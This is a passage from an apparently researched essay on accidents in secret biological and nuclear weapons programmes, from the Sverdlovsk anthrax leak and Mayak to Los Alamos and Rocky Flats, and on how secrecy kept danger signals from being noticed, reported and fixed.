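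The sources agree that nobody told the people of Sverdlovsk about the accident, but disagree about whether the Ministry of Defence in Moscow knew. According to Scientific American, the compound's commander informed the ministry, which told him to keep quiet. If so, the ministry chose secrecy over the lives of people in the city. Dhawan and colleagues write that senior officers knew but did not inform the ministry. That would mean the officers hid bad news from their superiors, much as Scott Sagan's theory of organisations would predict.

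The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) reports that on 7 and 8 April doctors noticed that apparently healthy workers from one district were suddenly dying. They feared a contagious disease. Some doctors and nurses refused to come to work, while others stayed in the hospital to avoid infecting their families. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person in this way, and staff at Compound 19 could have telephoned the hospitals to tell them so.

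On 10 April the pathologist Faina Abramova recognised the signs of anthrax during an autopsy, and laboratory tests confirmed it the next day. By then at least 21 people had died.

### The tainted meat story

About ten days after the accident, according to Smithson, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. This cover story was plausible because livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the revolution, people can catch it from infected meat, and sheep south of the city were dying of it. Many of the officials and doctors who repeated the story may have believed it.

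Secrecy also misdirected the public health effort. Officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and put up posters about sick animals. Health teams disinfected kitchens, and police shot stray dogs. Volunteers went door to door with antibiotics, but gave them only to victims' households. The victims had breathed in the spores, often at work, so their workmates were in more danger than their families. At least 23 of those who died fell ill on or after 13 April, when doctors already knew that the disease was anthrax but not how people had caught it. Nobody can say how many of them preventive treatment would have saved. Guillemin concludes that secrecy led to misdiagnoses and to some deaths that doctors might have prevented.

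People could tell that the authorities were hiding something. Police supervised the burials and kept families at a distance, and some relatives feared that the state had taken the victims away for political crimes. Fire crews washed down buildings without explaining why. Guillemin found that this suspicion, along with the vaccine's side effects, put people off the vaccination campaign that began in mid-April. She estimates that about 30,000 people had a first dose. The later scientific investigation puts the figure at about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people eligible, or roughly 47,000.

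The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but Abramova hid her notes and tissue samples.

### How Meselson's team established the truth

In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of causing the outbreak through its work on biological weapons. Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister during the outbreak, came to the United States in 1988 with another Soviet doctor to defend the meat story. They presented 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and attributed 79 of the 96 to eating infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to investigate, thought they had made a plausible case but needed more evidence. He got into the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team went back in 1993.

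*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) counted 66 deaths. The investigators began with a list of 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes, and interviewed relatives. They then removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

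About a third of the dead had lived outside the affected district, so a map of the victims' homes was not much help. Guillemin, the team's interviewer, therefore asked families where each person had been during the day in early April. The team could establish both home and workplace for 66 patients, including some survivors. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived in it.

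The date of the release came from five apparent exceptions, men who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city but had attended reserve training at Compound 32, the army base next door. Their classes began on Monday 2 April, and they went home every evening. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson calling the result "definitive proof".

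Meselson and colleagues did not determine what caused the release. Later interviews attributed it to missing filters, but the timing in that account is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence. The wind blew in the right direction from about four in the morning until seven in the evening, and the reservists were there only during the day. If a night crew started the equipment late on 2 April, the release came too late to infect the reservists, so someone has probably misremembered a shift or a date.

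Estimates of the death toll also vary. Tucker and Zilinskas give at least 85, while Dhawan and colleagues mention witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand. The figure of 66 has the best support. Guillemin points out that neither Abramova's hidden notes nor the cemetery revealed many extra victims. When President Yeltsin offered pensions to the families in 1992, only four new families came forward.

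The accident also killed ten of the roughly 15,000 people who lived in the two military compounds. Vaccination gave some protection to those who worked directly with anthrax, but their neighbours and most of the city lacked it.

Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. Russian diplomats later went back to blaming contaminated meat. The programme seems to have responded mainly by moving the dangerous work elsewhere. Ken Alibek, who ran a bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later defected, wrote that the leadership transferred anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk.

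### The death of Nikolai Ustinov

Ustinov was a senior scientist at Vector, a Biopreparat virus institute in Siberia. In the spring of 1988 he was injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus when he pricked himself with the needle. He was in a containment suite, but according to Smithson he was wearing two layers of thin gloves instead of the thick mitts staff usually wore for work with animals. He died. Smithson blames Vector's lack of antiserum, a treatment made from the blood of immune people or animals, but it might not have saved him.

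Smithson dates Ustinov's accident to May, but Tucker and Zilinskas say he died on 30 April. Smithson adds that the pathologist who examined his body reportedly caught the virus and died too. Tucker and Zilinskas do not mention this, but they record another Marburg infection at Vector two or three years later, which the patient survived.

Ustinov had a direct self-interest in safety. He knew what was in the syringe, and the thicker mitts might have saved his life. But people who do dangerous work every day get used to the danger, and thick mitts make delicate work harder.

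If Vector learned from the earlier accident, the lesson did not last. In May 2004 another of its scientists, Antonina Presnyakova, died after pricking herself while working with guinea pigs infected with Ebola. The institute was officially doing civilian research by then, so this kind of accident did not require a secret weapons programme.

### Iraq

Iraq's biological weapons programme had only about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, by Smithson's estimate. It took some care at first. Rihab Taha, a microbiologist with a British doctorate who led the research from the mid-1980s, made her scientists practise on harmless substitutes before they handled dangerous germs. This precaution took little effort, and the programme did not yet face a deadline for producing weapons.

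That changed in 1990, when Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the programme, ordered a crash effort to produce biological weapons. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, its scientists were preparing for a likely war with an American-led coalition. They took over civilian plants, including a vaccine factory, and filled the last weapons just before 15 January 1991, the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait.

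United Nations inspectors later found it hard to believe that the Iraqis had done this in buildings without physical containment. The inspectors called one team's working methods a biosafety fiasco. The soldiers who guarded and moved the weapons may not have known that there were germs inside. Kamal told Saddam that people working on the programme had been exposed, so in this case the leader knew of the danger. But he still wanted the weapons, and the people exposed were his employees, who had good reason to fear him more than the germs.

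Smithson rates Soviet biosafety as advanced, though accidents still occurred, and Iraq's as rudimentary to moderate. Yet the Soviet programme is known to have killed many more bystanders, although the number of Iraqis who fell ill is unknown. The Soviet programme had more than a hundred times as many staff and ran for decades, so even a small daily chance of failure could eventually lead to a disaster.

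### Unit 731 and Aum Shinrikyo

The worst self-inflicted harm may have happened in China during the Second World War. Unit 731, a Japanese army unit based in occupied Manchuria, developed biological weapons and killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. In 1942 it helped spread disease in the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi, where the Japanese army was fighting. According to the historian Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994), a captured Japanese soldier later told American interrogators that Japanese troops had overrun a contaminated area and more than 10,000 of them had quickly fallen ill. He said he had seen records of more than 1,700 deaths, mainly from cholera, and suspected that his superiors had understated the number.

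The numbers depend heavily on this one man's account. Natural outbreaks of cholera and dysentery also killed soldiers in wartime China, so Unit 731 may not have caused all of the deaths. If the account is broadly right, though, ordinary soldiers suffered the consequences of the attack, while the specialists who planned it mostly escaped them.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had no army or government behind it. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed some of its imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They found that repeated accidents in both the cult's biological and chemical work did not deter it. One member fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned, but he did not get sick, apparently because the cult had failed to make the deadly germs it wanted.

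Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas was more dangerous. In 1993, when cult members tried to kill the leader of another religious group, they accidentally poisoned one of their own men, Tomomitsu Niimi, who nearly died before the cult's doctors treated him. The attack failed, but Aum still went on to use the gas against the public. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, left the dangerous work to followers who thought he was holy, and their injuries gave him little personal reason to be careful.

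### Fort Detrick

The United States ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1943 to 1969, with its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the programme had an organised safety department. Arnold Wedum, the physician who ran the department for more than twenty years, studied how workers became infected and promoted better equipment, such as sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. In 1955 safety staff from Detrick met colleagues from two other army sites to compare experience, and they continued to meet every year. At first only people with security clearance could attend, but some sessions were unclassified from 1957, and the meetings eventually grew into the American Biological Safety Association.

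In a 1997 chapter of a US Army medical textbook, Edward Eitzen and Ernest Takafuji report 456 work-related infections at Detrick and three deaths, two from anthrax in 1951 and 1958 and one from a viral disease in 1964. The infection rate was below ten per million hours worked, which compared well with other laboratories of the time but was not low by the standards of most jobs. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so at ten infections per million hours, one worker in fifty would be infected every year.

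Detrick is good evidence that a secret programme with a hostile purpose can take safety seriously. Self-interest probably helped, because each infection took a trained worker away from the laboratory, but Soviet managers had the same incentive. Detrick clearly also had staff whose job was to find out why accidents happened, and who could share what they learned with other sites.

### Why nobody can compare the rates

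Researchers cannot tell whether a Soviet laboratory worker was in more danger than one at Detrick. They don't know how many accidents the Soviet programme had or how many people were at risk, so they cannot calculate an accident rate. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that all documents from the time about the offensive programme were still classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked for Biopreparat. But the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part of the programme, including Compound 19, and Zilinskas found that nobody from the ministry had spoken truthfully about it.

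Known cases are a poor guide to how many infections each programme had. The accounts described here include only a handful among Soviet laboratory staff, compared with 456 at Detrick, although the Soviet programme was far larger and lasted more than twice as long. If 5,000 Soviet workers handled dangerous germs for twenty years, a rate of ten infections per million working hours would mean about 2,000 infections. Soviet laboratories may have been exceptionally safe, but it is much more likely that most of their infections never became public. Detrick's total is high partly because Detrick kept a count of its infections.

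The Soviet accidents that became known are not a fair sample either. The one at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in a large city, and a pathologist saved some of the evidence. The Aralsk report came out because Kazakhstan became independent and a Kazakh scientist gave a copy to American researchers. If a technician died inside a closed military institute, outsiders might never have heard of it.

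Accidents in hostile or secret programmes don't prove that these programmes are less safe than others, because ordinary laboratories have accidents too. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks around the world between 1901 and 2024, and many had nothing to do with weapons. In April 1955 the American company Cutter Laboratories supplied polio vaccine that contained live virus, which led to 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

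The responses differed more clearly. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by 27 April, about two weeks after the first children received it, while the people of Sverdlovsk waited thirteen years for an official admission. The United States was not fully open either. Dhawan and colleagues note that a second company's polio vaccine caused 37 cases and that the report on them stayed confidential.

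## Accidents in nuclear weapons production

Nuclear factories are better documented than germ laboratories, largely because radiation is easy to measure. Many workers wore badges that recorded their dose, and since the 1990s Russian and Western scientists have compared the readings with death certificates. The results show fairly well who received the radiation and when doses fell.

### Mayak's first workers

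The Soviet Union built the Mayak complex in the southern Urals between 1945 and 1948 to make plutonium for its first bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, for years the head of Stalin's secret police, ran the project and was in a great hurry. The workers lived nearby in a secret, closed city, now called Ozyorsk.

Until 1953, Mayak workers received an average of about 200 milligrays a year or more, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015). A milligray measures the radiation energy that a body absorbs. Natural sources give most people the equivalent of two or three a year, and the usual limit for nuclear workers today is about 20. Some Mayak workers accumulated as much as 10,000, which would kill anyone who received it all at once. Many also breathed in plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators.

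Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, also started up in secrecy and haste, during the Second World War. Yet *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received substantially more radiation than Hanford's, and more on average than the Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. Secrecy and haste therefore can't fully explain Mayak's higher doses. Hanford's specialists enforced daily limits from the beginning, while managers at Mayak let workers exceed the limits there.

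Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, followed 25,757 people who started work at Mayak between 1948 and 1982. Those hired by 1953 received an average of 690 mGy from sources outside the body, compared with 59 mGy for those hired after 1972. Every 1,000 mGy raised the risk of dying from a solid cancer by 12 to 16 per cent, depending on whether the researchers allowed for plutonium, so the average early worker's risk was 8 to 11 per cent higher. These figures leave out cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects. *Lung Cancer in the Mayak Workers Cohort* counts 930 deaths from lung cancer, although smoking must explain many of them.

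A manager in Ozyorsk could easily have missed this harm. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, men who had worked in Mayak's main plants died at about two thirds of the national rate. The plants had hired healthy people, and the city offered better pay and housing than most of the country. Anyone who had died young from the early exposures had also died long before 1998. Researchers needed workers' individual doses and decades of follow-up to detect the extra cancers. But managers could hardly have missed the cases of acute radiation sickness. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* mentions 43 workers who developed it after large, sudden doses.

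Some of the people in charge shared the danger. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, helped sort damaged fuel during an emergency at the first reactor in early 1949. Efim Slavsky, then Mayak's chief engineer, later said that Kurchatov might have died if he had stayed until the job was done. But Stalin and Beria set the deadlines from Moscow, far from the radiation, and Kurchatov had good reason to fear what they would do to him if the bomb was late.

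### The Techa River

Mayak dumped liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied the villages downstream with drinking water. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 76 million cubic metres, with about 95 per cent of the radioactivity entering the river between March 1950 and November 1951. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) report in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* that more than 30,000 people lived in villages along the river's banks during the following decade.

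In August 1951 the authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino, seven kilometres from the point of release. The other villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954. By then people had taken in nearly all the radioactive strontium they would get from the river. Strontium settles in the bones, so it went on irradiating their marrow for years. The authorities evacuated Metlino in 1956 but did not evacuate Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres from the plant.

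*Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950-2007)* followed 29,730 riverside residents, of whom 2,303 died of solid cancers, and attributed about 50 of those deaths to radiation. The true number could be close to zero or about twice as high, because the effect is small compared with the ordinary cancer rate. Leukaemia is easier to link to radiation, and *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an analysis that attributed about 40 per cent of 50 leukaemia deaths to it. The death toll is therefore probably in the dozens, although the size of the releases might suggest thousands. Those who died were villagers who had no part in the decision and did not know what was in their water.

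Mayak sharply cut its discharges into the river in late 1951, long before any outsider could demand it. It instead sent much of the waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake near the plant. In 1967 the lake partly dried out, and wind spread radioactive sediment over 1,800 square kilometres, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*.

### The 1957 explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded. Its cooling system had failed, nobody had repaired it, and the instruments for monitoring the tanks were inadequate. The blast was chemical, not nuclear. Most of the radioactive material fell near the tank, but about a tenth drifted north-east for roughly 300 kilometres.

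Planners had deliberately put the closed city upwind of the plant, which spared it the worst of the contamination. But workers still brought some home on buses and boots, and the street where the plant's managers lived was one of the most contaminated in the city. City officials then stopped vehicles from the plant at a checkpoint and made everyone wash their shoes, whatever their rank.

The villages downwind waited longer for help. The authorities took about a week to begin evacuating the three worst-hit villages, which had roughly a thousand inhabitants. Other villages waited between eight months and nearly two years. About 10,000 people eventually lost their homes, and at first nobody told them why. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* cites external doses of 650 to 1,300 mGy for people in the most contaminated villages, who left within about ten days.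 That is roughly one to two times what the average early Mayak worker received in a whole career. Other estimates for the same villages are somewhat lower.

Some popular accounts say that 200 people died of radiation sickness, but there is no good evidence for that number, and nobody has documented an immediate death from the explosion.

Slavsky, by then the minister responsible for Mayak, reported that the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer were mainly to blame because they had broken the rules for storing waste. Mayak's director also lost his job. The plant's managers may well have broken the rules, but Slavsky had helped run Mayak in its first years and was hardly a neutral judge of whether the ministry had asked too much of it.

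### The deaths at Los Alamos

The United States lost its first scientists to nuclear accidents after the war had ended, so a wartime deadline can't explain their deaths. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was testing by hand how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction. He was working at night without another scientist, which was against the rules. He made a mistake, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

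Nine months after Daghlian's accident, his colleague Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same piece of plutonium. Slotin relied on a steady hand when he could have used a safety device. His hand slipped, and he died nine days later. Seven other people in the room survived the burst of radiation.

Slotin knew the danger as well as anyone, and he had visited Daghlian in hospital. But he had done the experiment many times without harm, so, like Nikolai Ustinov at Vector, he had probably grown used to the risk.

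Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators about a quarter of a mile away. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists eight more accidents in experiments at the laboratory by the end of 1962, none of them fatal. Hugh Paxton, who worked there, recalls in the foreword that the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" when the first of them happened. Nobody was hurt in that accident because the operators were far enough away.

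The laboratory did not protect its plutonium processing workers in the same way. They stood close to their equipment and depended on everyone following the rules, and in December 1958 an accident killed one of them. Russia had a similar lapse in June 1997, when an experienced experimenter at Sarov, the country's oldest nuclear weapons laboratory, had a fatal accident while working alone. Working alone was against the rules there too.

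### Hanford and Rocky Flats

In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine by processing fuel much sooner than usual after it left the reactor. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from the air. The weather was worse than planners had hoped and kept much of the iodine close to the ground. Iodine gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, so children are most at risk.

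Nobody warned the families downwind about the experiment, which became public in 1986, when the Department of Energy released documents under pressure from local campaigners and journalists. Hanford's routine operations released nearly a hundred times as much iodine as the experiment, most of it in 1945. A later federal study of 3,440 people who had been young children in the area found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, though the doses were hard to reconstruct.

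The people in charge of the experiment did what they intended, so it was not a loss of control. But the risk from contaminated milk fell on local families, not on the officials who wanted to know more about Soviet plants.

Rocky Flats, about 24 kilometres north-west of Denver, made plutonium parts for bombs. A private company, Dow Chemical, ran it for the government. In September 1957 plutonium caught fire in one of the production buildings, and the fire destroyed the filters that should have kept plutonium out of the air. Some of the plutonium drifted towards Denver's suburbs. A second fire, in May 1969, was the most expensive industrial accident in American history at the time. Panels installed to shield workers from radiation helped to feed it. The fire came close to breaking through the roof, which could have contaminated a large part of Denver. Nobody died in either fire.

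The managers of Rocky Flats had strong reasons to learn from the first fire, which had also interrupted production. But residents heard almost nothing about plutonium outside the plant until after the second fire, when independent scientists in Colorado tested the soil. They found plutonium, much of which had probably come from leaking waste barrels rather than the fires.

The operator's incentives were still weak twenty years later. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and production never resumed. Rockwell, which had taken over from Dow, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, a record for hazardous waste offences. But government auditors found that Rockwell had earned more than that in bonuses for running the plant.

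### Counting accidental chain reactions

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people within a few metres, but it does not explode like a bomb and rarely affects anyone outside the building, so the harm falls almost entirely on the organisation's own workers.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 such accidents up to 1999, of which 38 happened in experiments or research reactors. The other 22 happened in plants that processed nuclear material:

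| | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950s | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960s | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Nine workers died in the 22 plant accidents: five in the Soviet Union, two in the United States and two in Japan. Seven of the Soviet accidents happened at Mayak.

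The Soviet figures are about twice the American ones, but nobody has divided them by the number of workers or the amount of material they handled, so they do not establish that Soviet production was twice as dangerous. Some of the plants, including the Japanese one, made civilian fuel rather than weapons. The table also leaves out other kinds of accident, including the Techa releases, the 1957 explosion and the Rocky Flats fires, which affected far more people.

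The number of recorded accidents also depends on how open countries are about them. The previous edition of the review, from 1989, listed eight plant accidents, seven American and one British. The review now includes Soviet accidents only because Russian safety specialists joined the American authors in the 1990s and spent evenings answering their questions. It lists no plant accidents in China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but that is little evidence of how safe their plants are.

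Even the plant managers may not have known about every accident. At Mayak in March 1953, two operators moved plutonium solution into a vessel that the log wrongly listed as empty. The building had no alarm, and nobody had trained them to recognise a chain reaction. They noticed that the vessel was hot, dealt with it themselves and finished their shift. Their superiors found out two days later, when one of the men fell ill.

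### Why the accidents happened, and why they became rarer

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every plant accident had several causes and that no accident resulted from equipment failure alone. They also thought that supervisors, senior managers and regulators always bore some of the responsibility. Most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when production seemed to be the top priority. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all the vessels in the Soviet plants had shapes that increased output at the expense of safety.

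In December 1965 a Mayak worker telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of one batch of waste and was given the figure for another. His batch contained almost 140 times as much uranium as he thought, and a chain reaction followed. Mayak was better prepared than it had been in 1953. The alarms sounded, everyone left, and specialists measured the radiation from a distance before three people briefly went back in to stop the reaction. None of the 27 people with a recorded dose received more than about 3 mGy. Within three years Mayak had replaced most of the equipment with safer designs.

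In December 1968, a shift supervisor at Mayak had two operators move plutonium solution with improvised equipment that the rules prohibited. This caused a chain reaction, and one operator later lost both legs and a hand to his injuries. Everyone got out, and the radiation control supervisor ordered the shift supervisor not to return. The shift supervisor tricked him into leaving, went into the room alone and apparently tried to empty the vessel. He set off another chain reaction and died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one death on a supervisor's eagerness to fix a problem before management discovered it, which fits this case. The shift supervisor seems to have feared his superiors more than another chain reaction, even though he knew one had already happened.

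In both countries, such accidents fell from about one a year around 1960 to roughly one a decade after the mid-1960s. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer equipment, better data, and staff whose only job was to prevent chain reactions. In the United States, lower production may have helped too, since the country stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and began to close plutonium reactors. Lower production can't explain the Soviet improvement, because the Soviet Union kept making large amounts of plutonium into the 1980s.

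The improvement is evidence for the self-interest argument, because two secretive weapons programmes greatly reduced a danger to their own workers with little or no pressure from the public. But they did so only after 16 plant accidents and six deaths. The danger was also hard to ignore, since a chain reaction is usually obvious, injures people on the spot and stops work. Managers can't blame the injuries on something else, such as bad meat, and the harm doesn't take decades to appear, as cancer can.

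The incentive has probably become stronger since then. According to an American Nuclear Society summary, a single criticality accident since the mid-1970s has tended to shut a plant for a very long time, and some plants have never reopened. The society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last such accident in the United States to 1978 and the last one reported anywhere to 1999.

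### What outsiders changed

Outside scrutiny came too late to explain the biggest improvements in worker safety. Average radiation doses at Mayak and the number of criticality accidents had both fallen steeply by the end of the 1960s, when few outsiders could see inside the plants. Scrutiny mattered more for people outside the plants.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both made weapons material and oversaw its own safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, but its successors still largely supervised themselves. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Americans began to examine their own old reactors and waste tanks more closely. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine safety at the weapons plants, and in 2000 it voted to compensate sick nuclear weapons workers.

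The Soviet Union kept the 1957 explosion secret for much longer. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, and some Western nuclear experts ridiculed him. The Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how the United States and Russia then spent three decades studying about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 people from the surrounding area. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States stopped funding the work, except to finish and publish it. Researchers learned a good deal about radiation from these studies, but the work began some forty years too late to help the villagers on the Techa.

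An official regulator doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. When a worker died at a private uranium plant in Rhode Island in 1964, the plant had been running for 131 days without a visit from the regulator. The Russian authorities learned only after an accident in 1997 that a fuel plant in Novosibirsk had changed its safety limits 13 years earlier.

### North Korea and Israel

The public record for newer or more closed programmes is so thin that it could be missing a serious accident. In October 2017 the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi reported that a tunnel at North Korea's nuclear test site had collapsed after that September's test and killed perhaps 200 people. The report relied on unnamed sources, North Korea denied it, and nobody has confirmed it. Seismologists detected an underground collapse about eight minutes after the test, but their instruments can't show whether anyone was in the tunnels.

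The evidence about people who lived nearby is slightly better. South Korean researchers examined 80 defectors from the area around the site and reported in 2024 that 17 had chromosome damage of a kind that radiation can cause. Smoking, age and medical scans can cause similar damage, and the researchers could not establish that the nuclear tests were responsible. If the tests did harm people, the victims were probably farmers, soldiers and labourers in a remote county, while the leaders who ordered the tests lived nearly 400 kilometres away in Pyongyang.

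Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and it says little about the Dimona reactor, where outsiders believe it made its plutonium. *Israel and the Bomb*, by the historian Avner Cohen, describes an accident there in December 1966 that killed a worker, but there is no detailed official account to check this against. In 2016 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that scientists had found 1,537 small defects in the ageing reactor's core, which means that somebody was looking for defects and told other scientists about them.

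Israel's leaders have more reason than North Korea's to worry about a reactor accident, because Dimona is less than 100 kilometres from Jerusalem and a large release of radioactive material could reach their families. Dimona's workers would still be hurt first. The state has compensated some former workers who developed cancer, without accepting that the plant caused it.

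## How secrecy keeps dangers from being known and fixed

Leaders can dread an accident and still fail to prevent it if nobody tells them that something is wrong. The two Mayak operators who found a hot vessel in 1953 did not know that the heat could mean a chain reaction, so their superiors heard nothing for two days. A danger signal is any such sign of trouble, for example a strange reading, a near miss or a worker's complaint. Five things normally have to happen before it makes anyone safer, and secrecy can get in the way of each:

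1. Somebody notices the sign. People who don't know what they are handling may see nothing odd.
2. That person reports it. Workers who have sworn not to discuss their jobs may have nobody they are allowed to tell.
3. Experts assess it. The person who would understand it may lack the clearance to hear about it.
4. Other sites learn of it. They may belong to an organisation that has no right to know.
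5. Somebody changes the equipment or the rules. Managers can put this off more easily when no outsider knows there is a problem.

### Feynman at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project purified uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while many of the physicists who best understood chain reactions worked at Los Alamos. Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the army wanted to keep the two sites separate. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not know what they were doing at all.

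The danger came to light by chance. Oak Ridge kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to find out why, against army policy. As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. The army took the alarm this caused as proof that nobody should have told the workers anything.

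The army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But the officers who decided what others could know were unaware that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. A much smaller amount of uranium dissolved in water could therefore start a deadly chain reaction.

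J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely collect in one place, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. Feynman found more hazards there than Segrè had, including boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. An officer asked him to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and let him explain everything.

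The staff then formed small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant that was supposed to stay safe if any one valve stuck. When they showed Feynman the drawings a few months later, he could not read them. He pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault. Feynman had pointed to it by luck, but the engineers could recognise it because they now knew what they had to prevent.

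Feynman told this story decades later, for laughs, and it makes him look very good. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but his account of the conversations depends on his memory. The accident record fits his story, since McLaughlin and colleagues list no accidental chain reaction in an American processing plant during the 1940s.

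Feynman also described young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After he took over and got permission to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in three months. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of supervisor, because the previous one had become absorbed in playing with the machines. But the soldiers also invented new methods, including a way to correct a mistake without starting the whole calculation again. People who know what a number means are also more likely to notice when it looks wrong.

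### Four levels of knowledge

The Soviet biological weapons programme restricted what its scientists knew much more systematically. According to Smithson, most new scientists thought they had taken ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a virus causes disease. They had instructions not to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories, which they found odd. Those who reached the second level learned of a secret military programme, but officials told them it was purely defensive. At the third level they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons projects and some of the links between them.

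Few scientists knew the full scope of the work in their own institute. A scientist who had a near miss could not easily ask the laboratory next door whether the same thing had happened there. A few senior people, such as Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, had access to information about the whole programme and might have spotted a pattern, but they depended on reports from people who had good reason to hide their mistakes. Smithson does not trace any particular accident to these restrictions, so nobody can say how many infections they caused.

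### Leningrad and Chernobyl

A better-documented failure to learn happened in Soviet nuclear power. The Leningrad and Chernobyl power stations both used a large type of reactor called the RBMK. Leningrad, which had the first one, answered to the secretive ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl answered to the Energy Ministry.

On 30 November 1975, an operator at the Leningrad nuclear power plant disconnected the wrong generator and the reactor shut down. According to Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, the crew hurried to restart it and withdrew nearly all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Part of the reactor overheated and a fuel channel burst. Radioactive material escaped, and nobody warned the people living nearby.

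The weapons ministry ran the accident investigation itself. It would not let specialists from the Energy Ministry, who were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, take part or even read the inquiry's materials. A trainee from Chernobyl who happened to be at Leningrad went to the control room the day after the accident, but he could not read the shift log because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees.

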